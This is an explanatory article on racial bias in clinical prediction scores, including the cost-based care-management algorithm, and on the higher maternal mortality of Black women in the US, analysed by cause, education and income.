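# Racial bias in clinical risk scores and automated care policies, and the case of maternal mortality among Black women

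## Clinical risk scores and what it means for one to be biased

A clinical risk score is a number from a prediction model that estimates the chance or size of a future event for a patient, such as a haemorrhage after childbirth, a return to hospital or next year's medical bill. Hospitals, insurers and public programmes use these scores to decide who gets extra care, a procedure or a warning, and who is refused. Researchers have found that some scores put Black patients at a disadvantage. The 2026 overview *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a much-discussed case in which a widely used algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted the cost of their care instead of their illness.

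Developers now also build such models for pregnancy and childbirth. In *Racial Disparities and the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Maternal Mortality*, a review of ten studies, dos Santos, Njoku and colleagues (2026) note that Black women in the United States often die from pregnancy-related causes at two to four times the rate of white women. That gap existed before the models and has many causes, so a biased score can be at most one of them.

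### From past records to a score

Developers build a model from the records of past patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows. They choose a label, which is the recorded quantity the model will predict, such as a diagnosis code, a blood transfusion or a sum of money. They also choose the inputs, such as age, blood pressure or earlier illnesses. A fitting procedure searches for the formula whose output agrees best with the label across all those patients. Anyone can then put a new patient's inputs into the formula to get a score.

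The classic formula is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

Here p is the predicted risk, x is an input, e is the constant 2.718…, and a and b are numbers found by fitting the model. For any x, p is between 0 and 1.

A risk score for haemorrhage at a second birth can use a single yes-or-no input, whether the woman had one at her first. *Recurrence of postpartum hemorrhage, maternal and paternal contribution* (Linde, Ebbing and colleagues, 2022) used Norwegian birth records from 1967 to 2017 and counted any blood loss of more than 500 ml as a haemorrhage. Of 720,761 women without a haemorrhage at their first birth, 49,822 (6.9%) had one at their second, compared with 16,721 (22.6%) of the 73,929 women who had one at their first. If x is 1 for a woman with an earlier haemorrhage and 0 for a woman without, fitting the formula to these counts gives a ≈ −2.60 and b ≈ 1.37. The score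 is then 1/(1 + e^2.60), or 6.9%, for x = 0 and 1/(1 + e^1.23), or 22.6%, for x = 1. With one yes-or-no input, the formula only reproduces the two observed rates. It becomes useful with many inputs, each with its own weight (a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …), because no hospital has enough past patients to count a rate for every combination. Machine-learning methods replace the sum with a more flexible function, but the steps are the same.

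The same Norwegian data show how much a score depends on the records used to build it. Among women with an earlier haemorrhage, 13.0% had another between 1967 and 1983, compared with 27.3% between 1999 and 2017. A formula fitted to the early births would have predicted less than half the risk recorded for the later mothers. Linde and colleagues suspect that some of the rise comes from changes in recording, since Norway introduced a new notification form in 1999 and had changed how it paid hospitals shortly before. Differences like these are the reason for external validation, which tests a model on patients from places or years not covered by its training records.

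### Advice, alerts and automatic rules

A score has no effect until somebody ties it to an action, usually one to be taken when the score reaches a threshold. The least binding use of a score is as advice. UTICalc, for example, estimates the chance of a urinary tract infection in feverish children aged 2 to 23 months. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes its first version, from 2018, which used five yes-or-no inputs, including race, and recommended taking urine by catheter at a risk of 2% or more. The clinician still weighs the recommendation against everything else known about the child.

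The choice of a 2% threshold is a medical judgement rather than a statistical one. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine needless interventions for each needed one. By the same reasoning, a 2% threshold means accepting up to 49 needless catheters for each infection found.

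Alert software computes the score in the background and interrupts staff only when it crosses the threshold. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) examines a Swiss intensive-care model that recalculates the risk of circulatory failure every five minutes and gives a warning when the risk for the next 12 hours is high enough. An alert helps only if someone responds, and the response can differ by race. According to dos Santos and colleagues, Black women are less likely than white patients with identical alerts to get prompt blood-pressure drugs or haemorrhage treatment.

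A score controls care most directly when software applies it as a rule. For example, the software may enrol every patient above a threshold in a programme, or turn down a request, without anyone looking at the case first. A wrong score then affects the patient without the check that is possible when a clinician receives the score as advice and has a chance to notice the error.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of US hospitals use predictive models of some kind. The estimate comes from a 2025 national survey, with responses from 2,203 hospitals weighted to represent the country. About 70% reported predicting risks for inpatients, 59% identifying high-risk outpatients for follow-up, and 53% using such tools to "simplify or automate" billing, a category that includes both assisting clerks and replacing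 them.

Hospitals most often get predictive models from the company that sells them their electronic record system. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 74% had some from that vendor, 68% had some from another company, and 55% had some they developed themselves. Hospitals that used Epic, the market leader in record systems, were about 21 percentage points more likely to have predictive models than otherwise similar hospitals with another vendor. One vendor's choice of label can therefore affect patients in many hospitals. Hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 6 percentage points less likely to have predictive models.

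### Measuring a score's errors

Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 women before they give birth and flags everyone who scores 15% or higher. These numbers are invented.

| | Haemorrhage | No haemorrhage | All | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 | 30% |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 | 5% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the score flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the event whom it flags, here 140 of 900, or about 16%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the event, here 60 of 200, or 30%. A midwife looking at a score knows whether the patient is flagged but not whether the patient will have the event, so she can apply positive predictive value more directly than sensitivity.

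Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and observed outcomes, and checking it requires the last column. The flagged women had an average predicted risk of 30%, and 30% of them had a haemorrhage. For the other women, both figures were 5%. The predicted risks add up to 100 expected haemorrhages, and 100 occurred. Researchers often report the ratio of observed to expected events, which is 1 here. A ratio above 1 means that the model underestimates risk.

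Van Calster and colleagues tested a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in the test, 434 had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, 414 of them with cancer, and missed 20 women who had it. Its sensitivity was therefore 95%, its false-positive rate 36% and its positive predictive value 72%. The model ranked women well but was badly calibrated, with 23% more cancers than it predicted. The positive predictive value was high in large part because almost half the women had cancer. For an event that affects one patient in a hundred, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would mean that fewer than 3% of flagged patients had it.

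To look for bias, researchers usually compute these measures separately for each group and compare them. This can mislead, because some measures can differ between groups even when the formula's risks are exactly right for both. For example, with a threshold of 15%, the Norwegian formula flags every woman with an earlier haemorrhage. Suppose its risks are exactly right for two groups, and that 10% of the women in the first group and 30% in the second have had an earlier haemorrhage. Calibration is perfect and positive predictive value is 22.6% in both groups. But because the groups differ in their medical history, sensitivity is 27% in the first and 58% in the second, and the false-positive rate is 8% in the first and 26% in the second.

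Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that where real disparities exist, even the best possible prediction for each group does not generally produce equal sensitivity or equal false-positive rates. A developer who equalises one measure may therefore have to unbalance another.

### Three meanings of "bias"

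Writers on clinical models use "bias" loosely. In *Artificial intelligence for predicting and preventing adverse pregnancy outcomes*, Bashir, Salad and colleagues (2026) list eight kinds, including sampling, measurement, temporal and access bias. Three situations matter for deciding what to repair: the model predicts less accurately for one group, the label means different things in different groups, or the model predicts correctly but the difference it predicts is unjust.

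Dos Santos and colleagues illustrate worse prediction for one group with a hypothetical haemorrhage model. Developers fit the model mostly to white women's records and find that raised blood pressure predicts haemorrhage. Because of systemic racism, Black women have fewer antenatal visits and fewer blood-pressure readings, so when a hospital applies the model to them, the inputs are incomplete and the predicted risk is too low. In an invented example of 1,000 women, 800 are white and 200 are Black. The model predicts 80 haemorrhages among the white women and 20 among the Black women, but 70 and 30 occur, respectively. The predicted and actual totals are both 100, so overall calibration is perfect, but the model underestimates Black women's risk by a third.

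The reviewers recommend improving the model. That is partly right, but a model cannot recover a reading that nobody took, so part of the fix is to take the missing readings. Most of the ten studies in the review did not report performance by race, so how often childbirth models fail in this way is largely unknown.

Better predictions do not guarantee better care, either. The 2022 version of UTICalc dropped race and added earlier infections and the duration of the fever. Anderson and colleagues found that this narrowed the gap in sensitivity between Black and non-Black children. They also estimated the value of the care that would follow from each version, on a scale derived from treatment costs, as 0.9504 for the old version and 0.9499 for the new. The gap in value between the two groups shrank, but by an amount that chance could explain. These values were calculated from a decision tree,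 not by following real children.

A label that means different things in different groups is harder to detect. If doctors diagnose a disease less readily in one group, the label "has a diagnosis" understates illness in that group. A model fitted to that label gives the group scores that are too low, and checking the model against the same label doesn't reveal the error. The cost algorithm in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* had this defect. Transfusion is a likely example in childbirth. If Black women with a haemorrhage are less likely to get intensive treatment, as dos Santos and colleagues report, then a model that predicts transfusion partly predicts who gets treated, though this is an inference rather than a measured result.

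The available measurements come from other fields. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) presents a method for estimating how many cases are missing from the data because of late diagnosis. In simulated patients, whose true illness the researchers knew, the ratio of observed to expected cases in the underdiagnosed group was 1.34 before correction and 1.02 after. In health records on chronic kidney disease, the ratio for patients without diabetes went from 1.55 to 1.01, although the true rate there is an estimate. The groups differed by diabetes, not race, but the mechanism is the same whichever group doctors underdiagnose.

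Jones and Glocker (2025) describe experiments in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that deliberately produced the same defect. They relabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy in collections of medical images, trained classifiers on the altered labels and tested them on correct ones. Accuracy fell mainly for the mislabelled group, and the loss was not statistically significant where group membership was hard to detect from the images. Race is easy to detect from chest X-rays. Leaving race out of a model's inputs therefore does not protect against a label that undercounts illness in Black patients.

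Dos Santos and colleagues change the haemorrhage example to illustrate a correct prediction of an unjust difference. The model now includes whether a woman lives in a neighbourhood with few obstetric services, which does predict bad outcomes. Segregation and disinvestment have left more Black women in such neighbourhoods, so their scores are higher, and these higher scores are accurate. Only a change in the services can lower the risk. If a developer deleted the neighbourhood variable or lowered the scores until the groups matched, the women would be in just as much danger, but the scores would no longer show it.

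How the score is used still matters a great deal. A high score works against the inequality if it brings a woman an extra nurse visit, but adds to it if it leads a small hospital to turn her away.

Records alone do not show which of these situations applies. Jones and Glocker point out that opposite causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well, so any method for measuring or removing bias depends on an assumption about how the data arose and a moral judgement about which influences ought to count. Suppose a hospital's records show fewer haemorrhages among Black women than its model predicted. The women may have bled less, or staff may have estimated their blood loss by eye and recorded it less often. Further analysis of the same records cannot determine which happened, so staff would need to measure blood loss by weighing it.

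## Deaths from pregnancy among Black women, by income and education

A death is easier to record than a haemorrhage, but someone still has to decide whether pregnancy caused it. In the United States, two offices of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, decide this by different methods. Nearly every national figure for Black women's risk of dying from pregnancy comes from one of these two offices.

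### Death certificates and expert review

The National Center for Health Statistics calculates the official maternal mortality rate from death certificates. *Maternal Mortality Trends in the United States* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the steps. Staff select certificates with a ticked box showing that the woman was pregnant when she died or had been within the previous six weeks. They then check the underlying cause of death that a doctor, medical examiner or coroner recorded. They count the death if that cause has an international disease code for a condition that pregnancy causes or worsens, so they do not count a fatal car crash.

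The Pregnancy Mortality Surveillance System, which CDC set up in 1986 with the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, covers deaths up to a year after pregnancy. According to CDC's *About the Data*, states voluntarily send in the death records of all women who died in that period, whatever the cause, along with any matching birth or fetal death records and sometimes media reports. Medical epidemiologists review these records, decide whether pregnancy caused or aggravated the fatal condition, and assign one of nine causes. The pregnancy-related mortality ratio is the number of pregnancy-related deaths per 100,000 live births.

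Death certificates count maternal deaths up to six weeks after pregnancy and the expert review counts them up to a year, but their totals are close. The certificates gave 649 deaths for 2024 and the expert review 665, and for 2021 the totals were 1,205 and 1,222. The expert count for 2024 leaves out Washington, DC, and the two Dakotas, but those places recorded only 33 maternal deaths on certificates in five years. The longer window should catch many more deaths, so the near match probably means that the reviewers reject a good number of the early deaths that the certificates count.

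Neither office can learn much about deaths from overdose, suicide or homicide, but state maternal mortality review committees can, because their members read medical records and sometimes interview people who knew the woman. The Policy Center for Maternal Mental Health, an advocacy organisation, considers the committees' work the best evidence on individual deaths. But the committees' 2022 data cover 45 states and do not provide a national rate.

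### The dispute over the checkbox

According to Tsai, in *NCHS Releases Final 2024 Maternal Mortality Data*, a national panel recommended adding a pregnancy checkbox to death certificates in 2003, and the last state added it in 2017. Because states added the box at different times, the national figures were not comparable from year to year, so federal statisticians published no official maternal mortality rate for 2008 to 2017. They resumed with the deaths of 2018.

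A certifier who ticks the pregnancy box on a death certificate by mistake makes a death from, say, kidney disease look like a possible maternal death. Petersen, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Pregnancy-Related Deaths*, warn that such errors may inflate even the expert-reviewed count, because reviewers also rely on the box when they have no birth record to compare it with. State offices now verify most certificates with the box ticked.

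An inflated total doesn't necessarily mean an inflated racial gap. Suppose the true rates were 40 for Black women and 10 for white women, and mistaken ticks of the pregnancy checkbox added 5 to each. The measured rates would be 45 and 15, and a fourfold gap would look threefold. Errors that fell mostly on one group could move the gap in either direction, so finding the true gap requires correcting the records. The American Hospital Association (2021) reported on a federally funded study that suggested the gap was wider than the 2.5-fold difference in standard analyses. The researchers also found similar rates for Hispanic and white women, whereas earlier analyses had found lower rates for Hispanic women.

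### The gap since 2018

*Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024* (Hoyert, 2026) reports a final overall rate of 17.9 deaths per 100,000 live births for 2024. The rate was 44.8 for Black women, 14.2 for white women, 12.1 for Hispanic women and 18.1 for Asian women. The last column of the table is the Black rate divided by the white rate.

| Year | All women | Black women | White women | Black ÷ white |
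|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 17.4 | 37.3 | 14.9 | 2.5 |
| 2019 | 20.1 | 44.0 | 17.9 | 2.5 |
| 2020 | 23.8 | 55.3 | 19.1 | 2.9 |
| 2021 | 32.9 | 69.9 | 26.6 | 2.6 |
| 2022 | 22.3 | 49.5 | 19.0 | 2.6 |
| 2023 | 18.6 | 50.3 | 14.5 | 3.5 |
| 2024 | 17.9 | 44.8 | 14.2 | 3.2 |

Black women had 13% of births and 33% of maternal deaths in 2024. That year, 212 Black women died of maternal causes. About 67 would have died if their maternal death rate had matched white women's.

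The 2021 peak was largely due to the COVID-19 pandemic. White women's rate has since fallen below its 2018 level, but Black women's rate has only returned to about its 2019 level. Thompson (2026), in *Black Women Hit Hardest By Pandemic-Related Rise In Pregnancy-Related Deaths*, reports a similar pattern from a study in *Obstetrics & Gynecology*, with deaths back to pre-pandemic levels for most groups but still significantly higher for Black mothers.

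It is less clear whether Black women's maternal mortality rate really fell between 2023 and 2024. The Congressional Research Service calls the drop from 50.3 to 44.8 deaths per 100,000 live births statistically significant, but Hoyert, whose data it uses, says the drop was not significant. The counts support Hoyert. Deaths fell from 247 to 212, and with numbers that small, the difference between the two years' rates has a standard error of about 4.4 per 100,000, so chance alone could easily produce a fall of 5.5.

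Provisional figures for 2025 put the overall rate between 16 and 17 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, according to the Policy Center for Maternal Mental Health. Eugene Declercq, who studies maternal mortality, described the figures only as promising, AM 920 The Answer reports in *US maternal deaths fell in 2024 and may have dropped again*.

The newest results from the expert-reviewed system cover a longer period, 2015 to 2024. In *Differences Between Urban and Rural Counties in Pregnancy-Related Deaths*, Busacker, Njie and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,357 deaths. Most of the women had lived in urban counties, because most women do, but deaths per 100,000 births were highest in rural counties at every age, for every type of cause and in most racial and ethnic groups.

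The expert-reviewed system also gives figures for groups that are too small for the official rate, and Black women do not have the highest ratio in it. In 2021 the pregnancy-related mortality ratio was 118.7 for American Indian and Alaska Native women and 111.7 for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women.

### Causes of death and preventability

*Trends in Pregnancy-Related Mortality in the United States* reports that expert reviewers identified 14,310 pregnancy-related deaths between 2005 and 2024, and that cardiovascular conditions were the leading cause in 17 of those 20 years. Infection, other medical conditions and haemorrhage were the other main causes. Deaths from infection rose by 86% a year between 2018 and 2021, when the category came to include COVID-19, and then fell by half each year. Deaths from haemorrhage, the complication hospitals most often practise for, rose by about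 7% a year from 2017 to 2024.

Petersen and colleagues compared the causes of 6,765 deaths between 2007 and 2016 by race. Cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, accounted for 14.2% of deaths among Black women and 10.4% among white women. Blood clots and hypertensive disorders of pregnancy, such as pre-eclampsia, also accounted for a larger share of deaths among Black women, while infection accounted for a smaller share.

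These shares can be misleading because Black women's overall death rate was 3.2 times white women's (40.8 per 100,000 births, against 12.7). Multiplying the shares by the overall rates gives about 5.8 deaths from cardiomyopathy per 100,000 births for Black women and 1.3 for white women, and 4.0 and 1.2 from haemorrhage. Black women also died of infection at about twice the white rate, though it caused a smaller share of their deaths, so no single disease accounts for the gap.

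Review committees report a different list of causes because they include deaths that the two national counts leave out. In their 2022 data, mental health conditions, which include many overdoses and suicides, caused 27.7% of pregnancy-related deaths. Crumpler (2026) reports in *Why are NC women dying during and after pregnancy?* that the top three causes in North Carolina from 2018 to 2021 were drug overdoses, infections and homicides. A hospital model that predicts haemorrhage or pre-eclampsia does not help prevent a fatal overdose four months later.

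The committees also judge whether each death was preventable. Petersen and colleagues cite an analysis by 13 state committees that put the share at 60%. More recent publications give higher figures, 80% in a University of Michigan release and nearly 90% in *Listening to Black Mothers* (2026), an advocacy brief from the National Partnership for Women & Families. All these figures rest on judgements made in hindsight, and the rise may reflect different states, years and standards of judgement as much as any change in care.

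The 13 committees found no significant difference between racial groups in the share of deaths that were preventable. This does not show that Black women received equally good care, because they died at a much higher rate and so had more preventable deaths per birth. If 60% of deaths in each group were preventable nationally, the rate of preventable deaths between 2007 and 2016 was about 24 per 100,000 births among Black women and about 8 among white women.

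### Education

Education protects white women from pregnancy-related death far more than it protects Black women. Petersen and colleagues calculated the pregnancy-related mortality ratio by education level for the same decade, 2007 to 2016. The last two columns compare Black and white women.

| Education completed | White women | Black women | Black ÷ white | Black − white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
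| Less than high school | 25.0 | 45.6 | 1.8 | 20.6 |
| High school | 25.2 | 59.1 | 2.3 | 33.9 |
| Some college | 11.7 | 41.0 | 3.5 | 29.3 |
| College degree or more | 7.8 | 40.2 | 5.2 | 32.4 |

Black graduates died at 5.2 times the rate of white graduates and 1.6 times the rate of white women who had not finished high school.

Black graduates had a slightly lower rate than Black women without a high school diploma, although the 5.2 ratio is often quoted as if the danger to Black women grew with education. The ratio is higher among graduates because white graduates had a rate less than a third of that of the least educated white women. Measured as extra deaths per 100,000 births, the gap between Black and white women was about the same for graduates as for women who stopped at high school. A model that used a woman's education but not her race would combine the very different risks of Black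 and white women into one score.

These figures are also not adjusted for age, and graduates tend to have children later. In 2007–2016, the ratio for Black women was 16.8 among those under 20 and 80.7 among those aged 35 to 39. For white women, it was 10.8 and 20.5. Later childbearing therefore raises the risk more for Black graduates than for white graduates, which may hide some of the benefit of their education. The figures exclude 687 deaths, about a tenth of the total, because the woman's education was not recorded.

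A newer study uses data from the same surveillance system for 2000 to 2019. Arline Geronimus, a professor of public health at the University of Michigan, wrote it with colleagues at Michigan, Harvard and the National Association to Advance Black Birth. The racial gap narrowed over those years. The University of Michigan, in *Deaths of white women with no higher education*, attributes this to a steep rise in deaths among white women with no more than a high school education and a fall in deaths among Black women with college degrees.

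The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, in *The Racial Gap in Maternal Mortality Rates by Education Level*, gives the study's figures. Deaths rose by 92% among the less-educated white women, compared with 9% among less-educated Black women, and fell by more than 1% a year among Black graduates. In 2019, per 100,000, the rates were:

- 36.74 for Black women with no more than a high school diploma
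- 23.34 for white women with no more than a high school diploma
- 26.21 for Black women with a college degree, more than four times the rate for white women with one

The gap narrowed mostly because death rates rose among some white women. In 2019, Black graduates still died at a slightly higher rate than the least educated white women (26.21 against 23.34), but the gap was much smaller than the earlier 1.6-fold difference.

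The figures from the two studies should not be read as a single trend. A fall of a little over 1% a year is far too slow to bring the rate for Black graduates from an average of 40.2 in 2007–2016 down to 26.21 in 2019. The rates must have been calculated differently, perhaps by adjusting for age.

States also added the checkbox between 2000 and 2019, so some of the rise among white women could be due to better detection or boxes ticked by mistake. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the checkbox should have affected Black and white women in roughly the same way. Calculated from the percentages, the rate rose by about 11 deaths per 100,000 among less-educated white women and about 3 per 100,000 among less-educated Black women.

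### Income

Birth and death certificates do not record income, so studies of this question had usually relied on the average income of a woman's county. In *Maternal and Infant Health Inequality*, Kennedy-Moulton, Miller and colleagues (2022) instead linked records from different agencies.

The researchers took all California births from 2007 to 2016 and kept the first births, about 1.96 million. The Census Bureau replaced each name with an anonymous number, which the researchers used to find the parents' tax records. They averaged family income over the two years before the birth and ranked families within each birth year. Social Security records gave the date of any death, and hospital records, available for 2007 to 2012, gave the complications.

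In this study, a maternal death is the death of the mother from any cause within a year of the birth, a broader definition than the one used in the national counts. The researchers didn't need the checkbox, which removes one source of error, but they also counted women who died in car crashes. Their rates cannot be compared directly with the official ones.

#### Deaths of mothers

Poorer mothers died more often. In the poorest twentieth of families, 3.3 mothers per 10,000 died within a year, compared with 1.1 in the richest twentieth (p = 0.002).

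Deaths were so few that the comparison by race had to use fifths of the income distribution. About 2.7 per 10,000 Black mothers in the richest fifth died, as did about 2.7 per 10,000 white mothers in the poorest fifth. This is the source of the common claim that the richest Black mothers are as likely to die as the poorest white mothers.

If a group of 20,000 mothers had a true risk of 2.7 per 10,000, an average of 5.4 would die, but the number would be between 2 and 10 in about 95% of such groups. The measured rate could therefore easily be 1 or 5 per 10,000. Kennedy-Moulton and colleagues describe their figures for separate racial groups as noisy. The matching rates of 2.7 are good evidence that high income does not bring Black mothers' risk down to that of rich white mothers, but weak evidence that the two groups with those rates have the same true risk.

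At the 2024 rate, a hospital with 3,000 births a year would see one maternal death about every two years, so developers train prediction models on complications instead.

#### Severe complications

Severe maternal morbidity is much more common than death, and the researchers had data on it for about 1.21 million births. Among all mothers, the rates were highest at both ends of the income scale. Rich mothers are older and more often have twins. After the researchers adjusted for age, twins, foreign birth and whether the parents filed a joint tax return, the rate fell steadily as income rose.

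Black mothers had higher rates than white mothers at every income level. This comparison includes many more events than the comparison of deaths, so it is the stronger evidence that higher income doesn't close the gap in mothers' health.

#### Infants

The results for babies are the most precise. Among Black families in the richest twentieth, 13.1% of babies had a low birth weight (under 2,500 grams) and 13.8% were born before 37 weeks, compared with 7.4% and 9.4% among white families in the poorest twentieth. Both differences were statistically significant.

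The comparison of infant deaths is less certain than that of birth weight. In the richest tenth of families, 4.3 Black babies per 1,000 died before their first birthday, compared with 3.5 white babies per 1,000 in the poorest tenth, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.58). Newspaper accounts tend to treat these outcomes as one, which makes the comparisons of deaths seem as certain as the birth-weight result.

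Besides its small numbers, the study is limited to one state, and California had the lowest maternal mortality rate of any state with published figures between 2020 and 2024, at 10.8. The study leaves out families with no recorded income and probably misses some deaths of mothers without a Social Security number. Two years of income is also a poor guide to wealth, and Black and white families with the same earnings often have very different savings. Kennedy-Moulton and colleagues conclude that differences in average income are unlikely to explain most of the racial gap in maternal deaths, which seems right as far as income goes.

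### Explanations for the gap

High blood pressure is more common among Black women and less often under control, as Petersen and colleagues note, and it raises the risk of dying in pregnancy. This fits the larger share of deaths among Black women from cardiomyopathy and hypertensive disorders. It fits less well with a national study they cite, in which Black and white women developed five pregnancy complications about equally often, but Black women who had them were significantly more likely to die.

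That finding draws attention to what happens after women fall ill rather than to who falls ill. Prior health may still matter, because a woman with years of untreated hypertension may be less able to survive the same complication. The National Partnership for Women & Families reports that the gap persists after researchers control for prior health, income, education and age. But researchers can only control for diagnosed illness. If doctors miss more illness in Black women, the adjustment will be too small, and researchers will attribute part of the effect of poor health to other causes.

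Geronimus coined the term "weathering" for the idea that long exposure to hardship, discrimination and pollution, and the effort of coping with them, ages the body early. If that is right, the gap in deaths from pregnancy between Black and white women should widen with age. Data from 2007 to 2016 fit this prediction. Black women under 20 died at 1.5 times the rate of white women their age, and those aged 30 to 34 at 4.3 times.

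After that age the relative gap stopped growing. It was 3.9 at 35 to 39 and 3.7 from 40 onwards, although the number of extra deaths per 100,000 births kept rising. Hoyert's death-certificate figures for 2024 fit the pattern even less well. The Black rate was 2.8 times the white rate under 25, 3.4 times at 25 to 39 and 2.5 times from 40 onwards, the last based on only 33 Black and 41 white deaths. The age pattern also can't show that stress is the cause, because years of poor medical care would produce much the same curve. Weathering does offer a reason why a degree or a good salary at 30 might not undo earlier harm, which most of the other explanations don't account for well.

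Black women more often give birth in hospitals with lower quality of care, according to studies that Petersen and colleagues cite. A 2025 study that South Carolina Public Radio (2026) quotes found the same, and also found that the difference in care between Black and white women would have been smaller if the women had gone to their nearest hospital. Distance alone therefore can't be keeping Black women out of better hospitals. Insurance networks, referrals, a doctor's affiliations or a hospital's reputation for how it treats Black patients might explain it, but this is speculation.

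Moving women between hospitals would have narrowed the gap but not closed it, and the study examined quality of care, not deaths.

Petersen and colleagues cite a systematic review that found implicit racial bias among health professionals, which can affect treatment decisions and how patients and staff deal with each other. That bias could lead to deaths through the delays in treatment after identical alerts that dos Santos and colleagues describe. It would also explain why the gap persists among rich and educated women, who can choose their hospital but may still meet the same bias there.

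Showing that staff hold biased attitudes is much easier than showing how many women died because of them. None of the mortality figures above can distinguish deaths caused by a slow response from deaths that occurred because the patient was sicker. Geronimus argues that the falling death rate among Black graduates shows what good clinical practice can achieve. She also says that bias in health care is "not the only structural driver", which is compatible with that argument.

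Petersen and colleagues list gaps in insurance coverage among the factors contributing to deaths from pregnancy. The Commonwealth Fund, a health-policy foundation, notes that few states in the Deep South have expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and that little has been done there about maternity unit closures.

Insurance coverage probably affects how many women die more than it affects the racial gap. Petersen and colleagues sorted the states into three groups by their overall ratio of pregnancy-related deaths to live births. Black women died at 3.0 times the white rate in the group with the lowest ratios, 3.3 times in the middle group and 2.8 times in the group with the highest. California runs an enhanced antenatal programme for women on Medicaid and another specifically for Black mothers of any income, but the racial gap persists there.

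Medicaid coverage for pregnancy used to end 60 days after birth in most states. Forty-nine states have now extended it to 12 months, according to the National Partnership for Women & Families. The extension could help a woman whose heart fails five months after giving birth, but that benefit would not show up in the official maternal mortality rate, which includes only deaths within 42 days of the end of pregnancy.

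## Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses a team of dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to choose patients.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest commercial scores of this kind. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outside researchers can rarely study these scores because companies keep their formulas and training data private, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the score's inputs, its output and the outcome it was trained to predict, as well as hospital records of what happened to the patients next.

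### The score and its two thresholds

The data came from primary-care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white with no other race or ethnicity. Many appeared in more than one year, so the analysis covers 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for white patients. About 71% had commercial insurance and 29% had Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. The patients' average age was 51, and 63% were women.

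For each patient, the software used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The manufacturer deliberately left out race. The software was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the coming year.

Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the primary-care doctor background information from the patient's records and asked the doctor to consider enrolment. More than half of the top 3%, who qualified automatically, cannot have joined, because patients enrolled in only 1.3% of patient-years.

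### Equal costs, unequal illness

The score was well calibrated for cost in both Black and white patients, so a developer who checked it only against cost would have found little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, however, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions, such as hypertension, diabetes and kidney failure. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average, 26.3% more than white patients, who had 3.8.

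A count of conditions includes only those doctors have diagnosed, so the researchers also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than white patients', and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Black patients also had worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, not deaths among the hospital's own patients, the researchers calculated that the blood-pressure difference implies a 7.6% difference in deaths from all causes, and the blood-sugar difference a 30% one.

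The researchers ran a simulation to express the gap in programme places. It swapped a white patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure is better read as a measure of how large the gap was than as the share an unbiased score would have produced, which is how Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers, presents it. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no score can predict perfectly. It also replaced white patients only with Black patients, not with sicker white patients from below the threshold. None of the models the researchers later built reached 30%.

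### Why accurate cost prediction misstates illness

Black patients cost an average of $8,442 a year, compared with $7,540 for white patients, but they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions compared with 1.20. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Among those with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower spending on inpatient surgery and specialists but higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis, a pattern that suggests late treatment.

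A simplified example shows why this makes the score biased. Suppose that each chronic condition leads to $5,000 of spending a year for a white patient and $4,000 for a Black patient. A model that predicts cost correctly gives a score of $20,000 to white patients with four conditions and to Black patients with five. In general, if k is the cost per condition and h the number of conditions, a score R that is correct for both groups requires

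R = k_white × h_white = k_Black × h_Black

and therefore

h_Black / h_white = k_white / k_Black

With the invented costs, the ratio is 1.25, so a developer could equalise illness at each score only by predicting Black patients' costs 25% too high. As long as the cost per condition differs between the groups, the score cannot be calibrated for both cost and illness. More records or a more flexible model would not remove the conflict, because more accurate cost predictions would reflect the difference in spending more closely.

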